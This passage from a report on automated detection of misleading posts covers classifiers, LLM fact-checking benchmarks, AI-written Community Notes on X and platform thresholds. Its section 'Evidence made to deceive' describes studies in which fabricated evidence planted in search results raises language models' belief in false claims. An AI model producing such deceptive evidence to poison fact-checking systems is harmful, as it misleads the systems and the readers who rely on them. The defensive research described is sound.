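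These scores are probably higher than a platform would get. The team discarded every preview on which the two labelling models disagreed. It also took the articles from a collection of trustworthy news reporting, so the full story was available and reliable.

### Half-truths and the fact-checker's explanation

A half-truth is a statement that is partly accurate but leaves out something important. In *Beware of deception*, Singamsetty, Madaan and colleagues (2023) trained a BERT classifier to sort PolitiFact's claims into true, half-true and false. They combined "half-true" and "barely-true" claims into one class because both ratings cover statements that hide relevant facts.

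The classifier received each claim with one or two sentences from PolitiFact's explanation of its rating. A second model selected these sentences by looking for the one that most clearly supported or contradicted the claim and the one that most clearly did neither. The classifier's F1 score was 0.82, compared with 0.72 when it received a longer extract from the explanation.

Of the 481 half-true claims in the test set, the classifier recognised 408, or 85%. It also called 96 of the 460 true claims and 68 of the 342 false ones half-true, so 71% of its "half-true" answers were right. (The paper's table labels these rows as the model's answers, but their totals match the number of claims of each kind in the test set, so they must be the correct labels.)

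The score is a poor measure of whether a model can detect half-truths on its own, because the evidence often reveals the verdict. For example, one television advertisement accused the governor of Florida of cutting education to pay for corporate tax breaks. The sentence that the team's method selected as evidence begins by stating that "the ad exaggerates". A model can classify this claim by recognising the word "exaggerates", without knowing anything about Florida's budget. Nobody would have such a sentence for a new claim, so this is a form of leakage. For this reason, annotators for *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025), a later project that also used PolitiFact's claims, deleted the section containing the ruling, along with any conclusions that repeated earlier information.

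Even without the ruling, a fact-checker's article is unusually helpful evidence because the fact-checker has already found the missing facts, which is most of the work in detecting a half-truth.

### The effect of wording on language models' judgments

A language model that sees only the headline has to rely on its wording. In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Zhang (November 2026) measured how much the wording matters. They wrote five headlines for each of 60 events, half real and half invented. One headline was a neutral baseline, and the others used a negative verb, emotional language with an approximate number, a positive angle, or a passive restatement. Four Chinese models rated each headline on five-point scales for how misleading it was and how serious the event was.

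The negative verb raised the misleadingness rating by an average of 0.74 points, with the largest increase in DeepSeek's ratings (1.06) and the smallest in LongCat's (0.33). Twenty people who rated headlines about the real events gave the version with the negative verb a rating 0.76 points higher than the baseline. The average effect was about the same for the models as for people, although Zhou and Zhang point out that the human sample is too small to show that the two are equivalent.

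The study presents the higher ratings as a weakness in the models, but they aren't necessarily mistakes. A headline with a loaded verb can mislead more than a neutral one about the same event, and the human raters evidently thought so. The study can't distinguish a model that correctly detects distorted headlines from one that rates any headline with harsh words as more misleading.

The severity ratings are easier to interpret, because rewording a headline doesn't make the event any more serious. Emotional headlines raised the models' severity ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points, and positive ones lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52. When the models also received the article, this shift shrank by 54% to 80%. Li's results suggest that the article also helps models judge misleadingness.

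Detecting manipulative wording helps only with headlines that look manipulative. The Tribune headline has no emotional verb or exaggerated number, so a model that learned to treat loaded language as a sign of misleading content would probably rate it as fairly harmless. The model would also flag some legitimate headlines about alarming events. Zhou and Zhang found that 25% of Chinese health headlines in a sample of 63,926 from three news outlets used threat, suspense or several manipulative devices at once, compared with 7% of finance headlines. The model could therefore also learn to treat health as a sign of misleading content.

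### RCMN: naming how a message misleads

*RCMN* (Yi, August 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether models can tell how a message misleads. It counts a message as misleading to the extent that the interpretation the message encourages differs from the one the evidence supports, even if every statement is true. One example is a social media post with accurate figures showing that a measure of poverty fell under Donald Trump and rose under Joe Biden. Readers would probably conclude that the two presidents' policies were responsible, but the post left out the pandemic and the temporary relief programmes that came with it.

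The dataset consists of 2,216 claims that fact-checkers examined between 2019 and 2025. PolitiFact supplied 47% of them and FactCheck.org 24%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the evidence from the fact-checkers' articles and proposed the labels, and people then checked both against the sources. An adjudicator settled the difficult cases. Each claim has written descriptions of what readers are likely to conclude and what the evidence supports. It also has labels for the main way it misleads, how emotionally arousing it is and what its author seems to intend.

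Among the 2,052 claims with an identified mechanism, invented or altered content and false attribution together made up less than a quarter. The most common mechanism was unsupported inference, in which a message leads readers towards a conclusion that its facts don't justify. Fact-checkers choose what to examine, so these shares don't describe online content in general, but they show how much of a fact-checker's work goes beyond spotting fabrication.

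Yi then gave five models much less information than the annotators had. Each model saw the claim, who made it, when and where, the event it concerned, the kind of source it appeared in and a short note on the context. They did not see the evidence, the fact-check or any pictures. In one example, the governor of West Virginia wrote in August 2023 that credit card debt had passed $1 trillion for the first time. According to the context note, he was criticising Biden's economic policies.

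The models were very good at predicting what readers would conclude. The share of answers with the same central meaning as the reference ranged from 84% for Qwen3-VL-8B to 97% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The context note often makes this fairly easy, though. For example, someone who reads that the governor was attacking Biden's policies can guess that readers are meant to blame Biden for the debt.

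Naming the mechanism was much harder. The table gives F1 scores for each category, with model names shortened. The bottom row is the unweighted average of the seven scores above it.

| Mechanism | Share of claims | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek-V4 | Gemma-4 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported inference | 24.8% | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Exaggeration | 22.8% | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
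| Omission or selective presentation | 17.6% | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Fabrication or alteration | 16.1% | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Wrong context | 11.2% | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Misattribution | 7.5% | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Not misleading | (63 claims) | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Average | | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The two strongest models did best on exaggeration, which often shows in the wording or in an implausible number. They did worse on omission and misattribution, because the claim alone doesn't show what its author left out or whether the person quoted really said it. The models may have seen some of these fact-checks during training, in which case they would score lower on new claims.

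GPT-5.6 Sol had drafted the labels using the fact-checkers' evidence. Without that evidence, its average score for naming the mechanism was 0.38. People had revised some of its labels, which accounts for part of the gap between its answers and the final labels, but the result suggests that the missing evidence was a bigger obstacle than limits in the model's reasoning.

For intent, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.97 on persuasive messages and 0.96 on distortive ones, which steer readers towards a conclusion the evidence doesn't support. The other four models scored between 0.43 and 0.61 on persuasive messages and between 0.42 and 0.82 on distortive ones. GPT-5.6 Sol produced the initial labels, so its high scores partly measure agreement with itself. The other models' results suggest that intent can be inferred only moderately well from the claim and its context.

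Yi also found that none of the non-misleading claims had distortive intent and suggests that such intent may be a strong indicator that a claim is misleading. But the definition of distortive intent already includes pushing an unwarranted conclusion, so almost any claim given that label would also be labeled misleading. Emotional arousal is a more independent measure. It was high in 58% of the misleading claims and 13% of the others. Using high arousal to detect misleading claims would still miss more than 40% of them, and the statistical association between arousal and misleadingness was weak.

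The benchmark can't measure how well models detect misleading content, because only 63 of its claims are labelled as not misleading. Among the claims with a definite label, a program that called everything misleading would be right 97% of the time. Yi acknowledges the imbalance and recommends adding many more ordinary, accurate messages.

### Which kinds a model can learn from labels

A classifier can learn to spot a headline that contradicts or distorts its article, because the two texts contain everything it needs. It learns from the labels how large a difference counts as misleading, and this should carry over to new subjects fairly well. Allen described a widely shared story from before the 2020 US election about military ballots in the trash, most of them votes for Trump. The headline didn't mention that there were nine ballots, seven of them for Trump. A model given the headline and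 an article containing those numbers could learn to flag the headline, as Li's fine-tuned model learned to detect missing background.

A model can partly learn to detect exaggeration and unsupported inference. It can detect that a message draws a causal conclusion from two numbers, as the poverty post does, but whether the conclusion is justified depends on what else was happening at the time. Given only the text, the model might learn that comparisons between presidents are often misleading, and would then flag the fair ones too.

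A classifier can't learn from labels alone to detect an omission if the missing fact is in neither the headline nor the article. To identify why the Tribune headline misleads, a model needs a rough figure for how many people die in any two weeks. A large language model has probably learned that figure, but it won't have learned a fact that became public yesterday, and more labelled headlines wouldn't supply it.

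Detecting displaced context, in which genuine material is presented as if it were about something else, also requires outside facts, though sometimes simple ones. In 2020, Facebook began warning users who were about to share an article more than 90 days old. That rule needs only the publication date, and it would cover the old NPR story about polio vaccines. It would miss a Washington Post article from August 2020 about a plot to use mail-in ballots against Abraham Lincoln in 1864. That article was new when it circulated among people who believed that mail-in ballots would be used to steal the 2020 election.

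Yi suggests that a model first assess the claim from its wording and context, which takes little compute, and then look up evidence only where the judgment depends on it. The first step could use a classifier trained on labelled examples, but the second requires a system that can find the missing facts.

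## Checking posts against evidence with language models

A text classifier gives the same text the same score even if the facts have changed since it was trained. A system that checks posts against evidence searches for relevant documents and uses a language model to compare them with the post's claims. Because the search supplies current facts, the model doesn't need retraining each time a fact changes, though it still relies on its training to read the documents and draw conclusions from them.

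The output of a language model that searches for evidence is easier to examine than a classifier's score. The model can give reasons and links, and a reviewer can open the links. A reviewer who gets a score of 0.9 from a classifier can't see what the score is based on.

### One post, step by step

The Facebook claim from May 2021 that a COVID-19 vaccine had killed an Ohio doctor is a fairly simple case. The system first identifies the post's claims: a surgeon died, he had been vaccinated, and the vaccine killed him. Only the cause of death is in dispute. The system also has to work out which doctor the post means. Many older datasets left out such details. For *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a collection of real claims now commonly used to test these systems, annotators added them, because nobody can check "unemployment is rising" without knowing the country and the date.

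Many systems then turn the claim into search questions, such as what the surgeon died of and what his family said, because a search for the post's own words may mostly return copies of the post. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chen, He and Li (2026) turned the published guidelines of the news agency AFP's fact-checkers into instructions that a language model can consult as it works. This raised accuracy on AVeriTeC by 2 to 5 points, depending on the model, and most of the gain came from better searching.

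The system then weighs the sources it has found. In the Ohio case, these might be an obituary, a photograph of the surgeon with his vaccination card, and a few dozen posts repeating the claim. The obituary is reliable but gives no cause of death. The photograph shows only that he had the vaccine. The posts all come from the same guess, so they count as one weak source.

Finally, the system gives a verdict and its reasons. AVeriTeC has four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. The last one includes claims that are technically true but leave out important context, so the Chicago Tribune's headline about the "healthy" doctor would probably belong there. If the system has only the obituary and the photograph, the right verdict on the Ohio claim is "not enough evidence". It becomes "refuted" once the system can find the statement from the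 man's wife about the cause.

Language models do not yet abstain at the right times. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested several open models on 300 AVeriTeC claims, giving them the same prepared evidence mixed with passages about other claims. A model with 9 billion weights was right on 186 claims, while a model from the same family with 27 billion was right on only 156. The larger model abstained far more often and was no more accurate when it gave a verdict. When the team left only the unrelated passages, the systems still gave a definite verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims, although they should have abstained unless they had memorized the answer.

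### Where labelled examples still come in

Some developers still use supervised learning to fine-tune the model that gives the verdict. Chen and colleagues list two systems built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, which scored 70.2% and 72.8% on AVeriTeC after this training. In the second, two models debate and a third is trained to judge the debate. When the much larger GPT-4o was the judge, without this training, the score was 65.4%. One likely reason, which Pavlíček and colleagues mention, is that an untrained judge tends to give a neutral verdict even when the evidence is decisive. Training on verdicts teaches a model how strong a conclusion fact-checkers draw from a given body of evidence. This is narrower than learning what misleading posts look like, and it probably carries over better to new subjects.

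Other developers use trained models to score drafts. For *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a small medical language model to predict whether people would find a note on a health post helpful. In their system, a note reaches this model only if another model has found its sources relevant and its text faithful to them. These earlier checks matter because a model trained only on readers' ratings would copy readers' mistakes. Wu and colleagues ran all three checks on health notes that Community Notes raters had found helpful, and only 73% passed. They conclude that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy, though some of the failures could be errors by the checking models.

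### Evidence that does not exist yet

A search helps only if somebody has published something relevant. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) gives the example of a false claim that half a million sharks could die to make COVID-19 vaccines. Reputable outlets would probably report this if it were true, but nobody has a reason to publish an article saying that vaccine production will not kill sharks, at least until a fact-checker takes up the claim.

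Fact-checkers refuted the claim by finding out why people believed it. Some vaccines use squalene, which manufacturers can harvest from sharks, and the claim was based on the assumption that the COVID-19 vaccines did too. Glockner and colleagues read 100 fact-checks of false or mostly false claims from PolitiFact and Snopes and set aside 25 that depended on material such as pictures and scam pages. Of the other 75 claims, fact-checkers had refuted 20 (27%) with evidence that directly contradicted them. In 49 cases (65%), they had traced the claim to its source and shown that the source didn't support it or wasn't credible. In five, they had found no trustworthy evidence for the claim.

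Tracing a claim to its source is hard for a program that only compares texts. For example, the claim that the Biden administration would start "spying" on bank accounts in 2022 came from a misreading of tax legislation. The legislation doesn't mention spying, so a program would have no basis for treating it as evidence without information linking it to the claim. Glockner and colleagues concluded that automatic fact-checking, as researchers had defined the task, could not refute most real misinformation.

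That conclusion is partly out of date. A current system can follow a post's links, look for earlier versions of a photograph and read the document behind a claim. For the Ohio post, it could find that the obituary gives no cause of death, but this would show only that the claim was unsupported. Someone had to ask the family before calling the claim false, and a system that searches the web can find the answer only after someone has published it.

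### How tests give the answer away

If a system checks the Ohio claim today, its search will return PolitiFact's article, and the system can copy the verdict. This is useful on a platform, where old claims often recur, but it is leakage in a test of whether the system can check new claims. Glockner and colleagues found that models trained on MultiFC, a large collection of fact-checked claims, relied on leaked evidence like this.

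Blocking fact-checkers' websites is not enough because other sites repeat their verdicts, so researchers also restrict the search to pages older than the claim. Some search tools don't allow this. *ClaimCheck* (2025) includes results for two OpenAI models using the company's own web search, but warns that users can't set a cutoff date for it. Where date filters do exist, they may still let later pages through.

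PolitiFact's article, or news reports about it, may also be in the training data of a model trained after May 2021, and no filter on the search will remove anything the model learned from them.

Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, measured both kinds of leakage on AVeriTeC. To test memory, they gave Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, about 2,550 claims twice without any evidence, the second time with placeholders instead of the names of people, places and organisations. The model labelled "Russia has developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19" true with certainty, and labelled the version with placeholders false with equal certainty. The share of true claims that it labelled correctly fell from 42% to 13%. Overall accuracy fell only from 71% to 68%, because the model now labelled nearly every claim false and about two thirds of the claims were false.

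Removing the names also removes information that anyone would need to judge the claims, so memory can't be the whole explanation. As a control, Lu and Setiawan ran the test on GPT-2 XL, whose training data ended in 2017, before almost all of the claims. Its answers shifted the other way, with more claims called true. This supports their view that Qwen remembered the outcomes, but GPT-2 XL is a weak control because it did worse than a program that always answers "false".

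To test how much the search gave the model the benefit of hindsight, they dated as many evidence pages as they could and ran Qwen twice, once with all the evidence and once with only the pages they could show were older than the claim. Accuracy was 84.4% with all the evidence and 78.2% with only the older pages. But for 54% of the claims, they found no page they could show was older, so Qwen had no evidence in the second run. For the remaining claims, the gap was 3.1 points, which they treat as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight.

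For a platform, the more worrying result may be that evidence from before the claim raised Qwen's score by only about three points from the 75.3% it reached with no evidence. The real benefit is probably larger, since some older pages surely had no readable date, but a system that has to judge a claim on the day it appears will often be limited to similar evidence.

### AVeriTeC and the tests that followed

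The AVeriTeC dataset contains 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined. Annotators broke each fact-check into questions, answered them from web pages other than the fact-check, and gave a verdict. Their search tool showed only pages from before the claim. Another annotator, who had not seen the fact-check, then gave a verdict from the questions and answers alone. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the work, and the team dropped the claim if the verdicts still differed.

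Schlichtkrull and colleagues also ordered the claims by date, and the test claims are the latest, from November 2020 to December 2021. A model whose training data ended before that period could not have memorised them, but no current model's training data ends that early. The researchers described their protection against evidence published after a claim as approximate. Annotators used the fact-check's date when they couldn't find the claim's, and Google sometimes misdates pages. Lu and Setiawan found that 19% of the answers they could date reliably came from pages published after the claim.

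The best result Chen and colleagues report on AVeriTeC is 76.9%, from their own system using the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They tested it on 491 claims from the development set, where labeling every claim as refuted would score about 61%. They compare results like this with scores above 81.6% for systems given the annotators' own evidence, and conclude that search is the main bottleneck.

The labels may be nearly as large an obstacle. When a second set of annotators relabeled 100 claims, kappa was 0.62. Schlichtkrull and colleagues used a version of kappa that treats the four verdicts as equally likely, so the two sets of labels agreed on about 71% of the claims. Even a perfect system could match such uncertain labels at most about 85% of the time.

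Accuracy also hides poor results on the verdicts that matter most for content that misleads without false statements. The F1 score of Chen's best system, averaged over the four verdicts, was only 48%. Pavlíček and colleagues note that in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition no system scored above 0.1 on claims labelled "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence or cherry-picking". *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) explains that the competition counted a verdict as correct only if the system had also found good enough evidence, and *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) reports that the winning score was 0.33.

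*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition that extended the test to claims with pictures. The organisers supplied a store of evidence published before each claim, excluding pages from fact-checking sites. The winner scored 0.55 and the organisers' baseline 0.11. These scores are not directly comparable with the 0.33, because the claims and the rules for judging evidence were different. The test claims run to March 2025, so newer models may have memorised some of them too.

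*VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) uses new claims every three months to keep models from answering from memory. Its software turns recent fact-checks into 1,000 claims with text, pictures or video, half of them acceptable and half false or misleading. Fact-checkers rarely write about accurate claims, so language models produce most of the acceptable ones by correcting false ones. Each claim has a score from −1 (unacceptable) to 1 (acceptable), and a model's error is the average squared difference between its scores and the correct ones. A perfect model has an error of 0, and a model that always answers 0, for "uncertain", has an error of a little under 1.

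The table shows results on claims from the first quarter of 2026, later than any of these models' training data. "Right" means the model chose correctly between acceptable, unacceptable and uncertain. In the runs with search, the models could not use sources published after the claim.

| Model | Right, no search | Right, with search | Error, no search | Error, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 89.6% | 0.45 | 0.18 |
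| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.4% | 90.5% | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 3.5 (397B) | 69.8% | 86.7% | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.0% | 77.1% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 82.9% | 0.64 | 0.39 |

Searching helped every model in the table, most of them a great deal. A model that reversed one verdict in 22 and got the rest exactly right would have an error of 0.18. All five models have successors, which would probably do better. Two specialised fact-checking systems did worse than the same language models with a plain search tool.

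The Gemini models were right on about 81% of the claims without looking anything up. Some false claims are presumably implausible enough to reject on general knowledge, but the wording of the corrected claims could also have helped the models identify them. Rothermel and colleagues found no sign that models had an advantage on the corrected claims, though they warn that a model fine-tuned on the collection might learn to recognize these claims by their style.

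They also tested the models without search on older claims. On average, error rose from about 0.6 for claims made before a model's training data ended to above 0.8 for later ones, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro it rose from about 0.3 to over 0.7. A static test of old claims will therefore overstate how well a model handles new ones.

### AI-written notes on X

Tests like these compare a system's verdict with a fact-checker's. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, instead deployed a system on X from November 2025 to January 2026. X lets AI programs propose Community Notes on posts that enough users have flagged.

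For each flagged post, the language model Grok searched the web and X for evidence. It was instructed to look for sources from across the political spectrum, and for reactions to the post, which can reveal that the post is a joke. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, then decided whether the post needed a note. It wrote no note for 29% of posts because they were unlikely to mislead anyone, and none for another 7% because the evidence was too thin. For the rest, it wrote a note. The program checked that the links worked and that the note was short enough, and used a model from X to score the note for opinionated wording.

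The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings to compare them with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts. On a scale where "helpful" counts as 100, "somewhat helpful" as 50 and "not helpful" as 0, raters near the political centre scored the human notes at about 79 and the AI notes about 10 points higher. The AI notes' advantage was almost the same among left-leaning raters, but only about one point among right-leaning raters.

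X nevertheless showed the public a smaller share of the AI notes (13.07%) than of the human notes (18.02%). Timing explains at least part of this. The program could not start until users had flagged a post, and where a post had both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The AI notes received a median of 22 ratings and the human notes 51, and X's formula holds back notes with few ratings. To remove this effect, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. This left so few ratings that hardly any notes of either kind passed the threshold, and the difference in how many passed was not significant.

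Raters can also tick reasons for their ratings. They were more likely to credit the AI notes with good sources and less likely to call them biased. When they rated a note as less than fully helpful, they called it incorrect about equally often for both kinds (24% and 23%), but they were more likely to say that an AI note was not needed (37% against 26%). This often happened when the program had taken a joke, satire or a personal opinion literally.

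The study is the best evidence so far that a language model can write corrections that people accept, but it is much weaker evidence that one can detect misleading posts. Users had already picked out the posts, so the program never had to find misleading ones in a full stream, where they are far rarer. The ratings cover only the notes it wrote, so they don't show whether it was right to decline to write notes on other posts. They also measure helpfulness, which Wu and colleagues found readers may confuse with good writing.

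Li and Bakker cite a May 2026 article by Alexios Mantzarlis reporting that eight AI bots were writing half of the notes on X.

### Evidence made to deceive

If a fact-checking program accepts whatever evidence it finds, anyone who can plant false evidence can mislead it. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys many such attacks, including ones that get fabricated documents into search results.

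Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, tested whether convincing fabricated evidence makes language models more likely to believe false claims. They had GPT-4.1 write false claims based on real news articles, then write supporting evidence, criticise it and remove anything that conflicted with well-known facts. Seven models rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5. On the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average was 1.9 without the evidence and 3.9 with it. Across all the models, belief in false claims rose by 93% on average. Cruder fabrications from an earlier method slightly lowered GPT-5's belief.

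The models in this experiment were given only the text. A person with only the text would also find a claim more believable after reading several credible reports that supported it, so a higher rating is not in itself a failure. The result is more serious for a checking system, which is supposed to verify that the expert in the report exists. The team reduced the effect by having a second model assess whether the evidence seemed designed to deceive.

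Checking every name and figure costs money, though. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used seven leading language models to write the 5,880 misleading articles in *VEX-Bench*, and another model to rate how much work each would take to verify. The ratings describe how hard an article looks to a reviewer deciding what to check, not how long a check took. The team also fact-checked the articles using Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search, which cost between 3 and 169 times as much as writing them. Some articles cited real institutions and government agencies for claims that the checker couldn't settle without an expert or unpublished data. "Not enough evidence" is the right verdict on such claims, but it may satisfy an attacker who only wants to create doubt.

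### One practitioner's photographs

Benchmarks lag behind the tools people build for themselves. *Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026) describes an agent, a language model that plans and carries out its own searches, which Caulfield had tuned on about 200 examples. In November he gave it 82 photographs from X, some authentic and some fake or miscaptioned, and it finished checking them overnight.

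One picture supposedly showed the singers Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying the video game San Andreas in 2004. The agent identified copies of the Xbox edition on the shelf behind them and found the publisher's announcement that this edition would not reach shops until June 2005. It also found an interview suggesting that the two had not met until about 2009. For a picture of the wrestler John Cena in a red dress, the agent found the original photograph from a film set, in which he wears a black T-shirt and a checked skirt. It matched the two images by the paper in his hand and the cars behind him.

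Here the agent was tracing a picture to its source, which Glockner and colleagues had thought systems in 2022 could not do. Caulfield says that many of the other checks relied on existing fact-checks, because the photographs were old or variations on old ones. He considers this normal, since professional fact-checkers do it too.

His account is good evidence that an agent can do skilled work quickly. But he chose the examples, built the tool himself and gives no error rate for the 82, and he says a person still needs to validate the results. He predicts that by the middle of 2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely automated process. He may well be right, but someone would still have to decide which verdicts to trust.

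### What a search cannot settle

Retrieval reduces some of the most serious weaknesses of text classifiers. A system that looks up names and figures would probably detect the altered facts that Nasir and colleagues' classifier missed. It can also find the missing fact that makes an accurate headline misleading, such as the ordinary death rate for the Tribune story.

Searching for evidence doesn't remove the difficulty with breaking news, because the evidence available at the time can lead to the wrong answer, and it can give a premature verdict more authority than it deserves. In 2020, a system that searched the news for the claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory would mostly have found articles dismissing it, and would probably have called the claim false and cited reputable sources.

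Publisher reputation again affects the verdict, this time through the choice of sources. Li and Bakker's program cited Reuters and the BBC far more often than the human writers did, and its sources had higher ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. This preference is sensible when a program has seconds to decide what to trust. But the Tribune is also highly rated, and a system asked whether vaccines kill healthy doctors could find its story and count it as support. People who distrust established outlets will also distrust verdicts based on them, which may partly explain why right-leaning raters saw so little advantage in the AI notes.

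Searching for evidence cannot show how many readers a post must mislead before it deserves a correction, or whether a comedian's followers will take a post as a joke. The language model has to guess or follow a written rule.

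## Setting a threshold and using the classifier on a platform

A platform has to decide how high a system's score must be before the platform acts on a post, whether the system analyzes the post's wording or looks up evidence about it. Test results are a poor guide to where to set this threshold, because misleading posts are usually much rarer on a platform than in a test set.

### How precision falls when misleading posts are rare

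Suppose users publish 1,000,000 posts in a day and 1% of them are misleading. The classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, which would be good for most of the systems described so far.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Not misleading | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,000 of the 58,500 flagged posts are misleading, so precision is 15.4%. On a balanced test set of 10,000 misleading posts and 10,000 others, the same classifier would flag 9,000 of the misleading posts and 500 of the others, and its precision would be 94.7%. Its error rates are the same in both cases, so the difference in precision comes entirely from the base rate.

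If b is the base rate, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then:

precision = (b × R) / (b × R + (1 − b) × F)

To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the classifier could wrongly flag only 1,000 of the 990,000 sound posts, a false positive rate of about 0.1%, or one-fiftieth of its current rate. In practice the requirement is stricter, because developers usually lower the false positive rate by raising the threshold, which also lets more misleading posts through. If recall fell to 50%, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.06%.

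Accuracy hides all of this, because a program that never flagged anything would score 99%, compared with 94.95% for the classifier.

A false-positive rate as low as 0.1% is also hard to verify. If, in a test, a classifier flagged none of 3,000 posts that weren't misleading, its developers could be 95% confident only that the rate was below 0.1%. The test labels would also need to be wrong less than 0.1% of the time, and the disagreements among Allen's professional fact-checkers suggest that labels are seldom that reliable.

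The 1% figure for misleading posts is hypothetical, and outsiders can't replace it with a real one for the largest platforms. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, told a UK parliamentary committee in May that it could not give prevalence figures for misinformation, although it does for bullying and harassment. If only 0.1% of posts were misleading, the same classifier's precision would be 1.8%.

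### Choosing a threshold from the costs of errors

A platform can make two mistakes with a post: act on it when it is sound, or leave it alone when it is misleading. Let H be the harm of acting on a sound post, and B the harm that acting on a misleading post would have prevented. If the probability that the post is misleading is p, acting does more good than harm on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. Rearranging gives the threshold:

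act if p > H / (H + B)

If wrongly acting on content is as bad as wrongly leaving it alone, the threshold is 0.5. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9.

The harm from each kind of error depends on the action the platform takes, so one classifier needs several thresholds. The table uses invented values for these harms, on a scale where an average misleading post does 10 units of harm if the platform takes no action.

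| Action | Harm prevented if misleading | Harm done if sound | Worth doing above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 10 | 90 | 0.90 |
| Reduced ranking | 6 | 14 | 0.70 |
| Warning label | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Human review | 8 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

Removing a misleading post prevents all the harm, but a wrong removal silences somebody who did nothing wrong. Reduced ranking shows the post to fewer people, so it prevents less harm and does less damage when it is applied by mistake. A label leaves the post where it is. With human review, the platform pays for the reviewer's time whether or not the post is misleading, so review is worth it when p × 8 is more than 0.5.

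These figures change what the platform should do with the 58,500 flagged posts. Labelling all of them would prevent 27,000 units of harm and cause 148,500. Sending all of them to reviewers would prevent 72,000 units and add 29,250. But at five minutes a post, reviewing one day's flagged posts would take about 610 eight-hour shifts. With these numbers, review is better than every automatic action unless p is above about 0.97, so the main reason to use automatic labels and reduced ranking is that reviewers are too few or too slow.

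When no reviewer is available, the platform should take the action with the largest expected benefit, which may not be the strongest action whose threshold the score passes. Here a label is best for scores between 0.5 and 0.79, reduced ranking between 0.79 and 0.95, and removal above 0.95.

The harm that removal prevents also varies between posts. Removing a post about a false cure that could kill people might prevent 100 units of harm instead of 10, which would lower the threshold for removal from 0.90 to 0.47. The harm from a misleading post also grows with the number of people who see it, but the cost of reviewing it doesn't, so reviewers should see a post with a 10% chance of being misleading and a million likely viewers before one with a 90% chance and a thousand likely viewers.

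This assumes that p is a real probability, but a classifier's score often isn't. Suppose developers trained the classifier on equal numbers of misleading and non-misleading posts. If its scores are correct for that mixture, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a post is misleading. On a platform where the base rate is 1%, the odds are 99 times lower, or 1 to 11, so the real probability is about 8%. A post would need a score of about 0.999 to have a 90% chance of being misleading. If only the base rate differs, the developers can correct the scores with a formula. Otherwise they have to label a sample of posts from the platform and check what share of those with each score are misleading.

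### The cost of a wrong warning

Researchers can measure some of these harms. For *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues recruited 2,159 Americans and showed them the same 40 real headlines about US politics, half true and half false. About half of the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it. Some saw only the headlines, and others also saw a verdict from ChatGPT 3.5 below each one.

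ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and the other two unsure. It did much worse on the true headlines, labeling three true, four false and 13 unsure. Belief in the four true headlines labeled false was 12.75 percentage points lower among people who had to see the verdicts than among people who saw none. Belief in the two false headlines labeled unsure was 9.12 points higher. The 18 correct warnings did not significantly reduce belief in those headlines. Overall, people who saw the verdicts were no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

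Participants who saw fact-checks written by a person did improve, by 18 points, mostly because they believed more of the true headlines. This isn't a clean comparison between people and machines, because the human fact-checkers knew the right answers and commented on the publisher's reputation, and the team collected that group's data about a year later.

The experiment is better evidence of how readers react to a wrong warning than of how often a current system gives one, because the wrong verdicts cover only four headlines and the 2023 model couldn't search the web. Still, 4 wrong verdicts on 20 true headlines is a false positive rate of 20%. At that rate, the platform with a million posts would show about 198,000 wrong warnings and 9,000 correct ones. Even if a correct warning helped as much as a wrong one hurt, the warnings would do far more harm than good.

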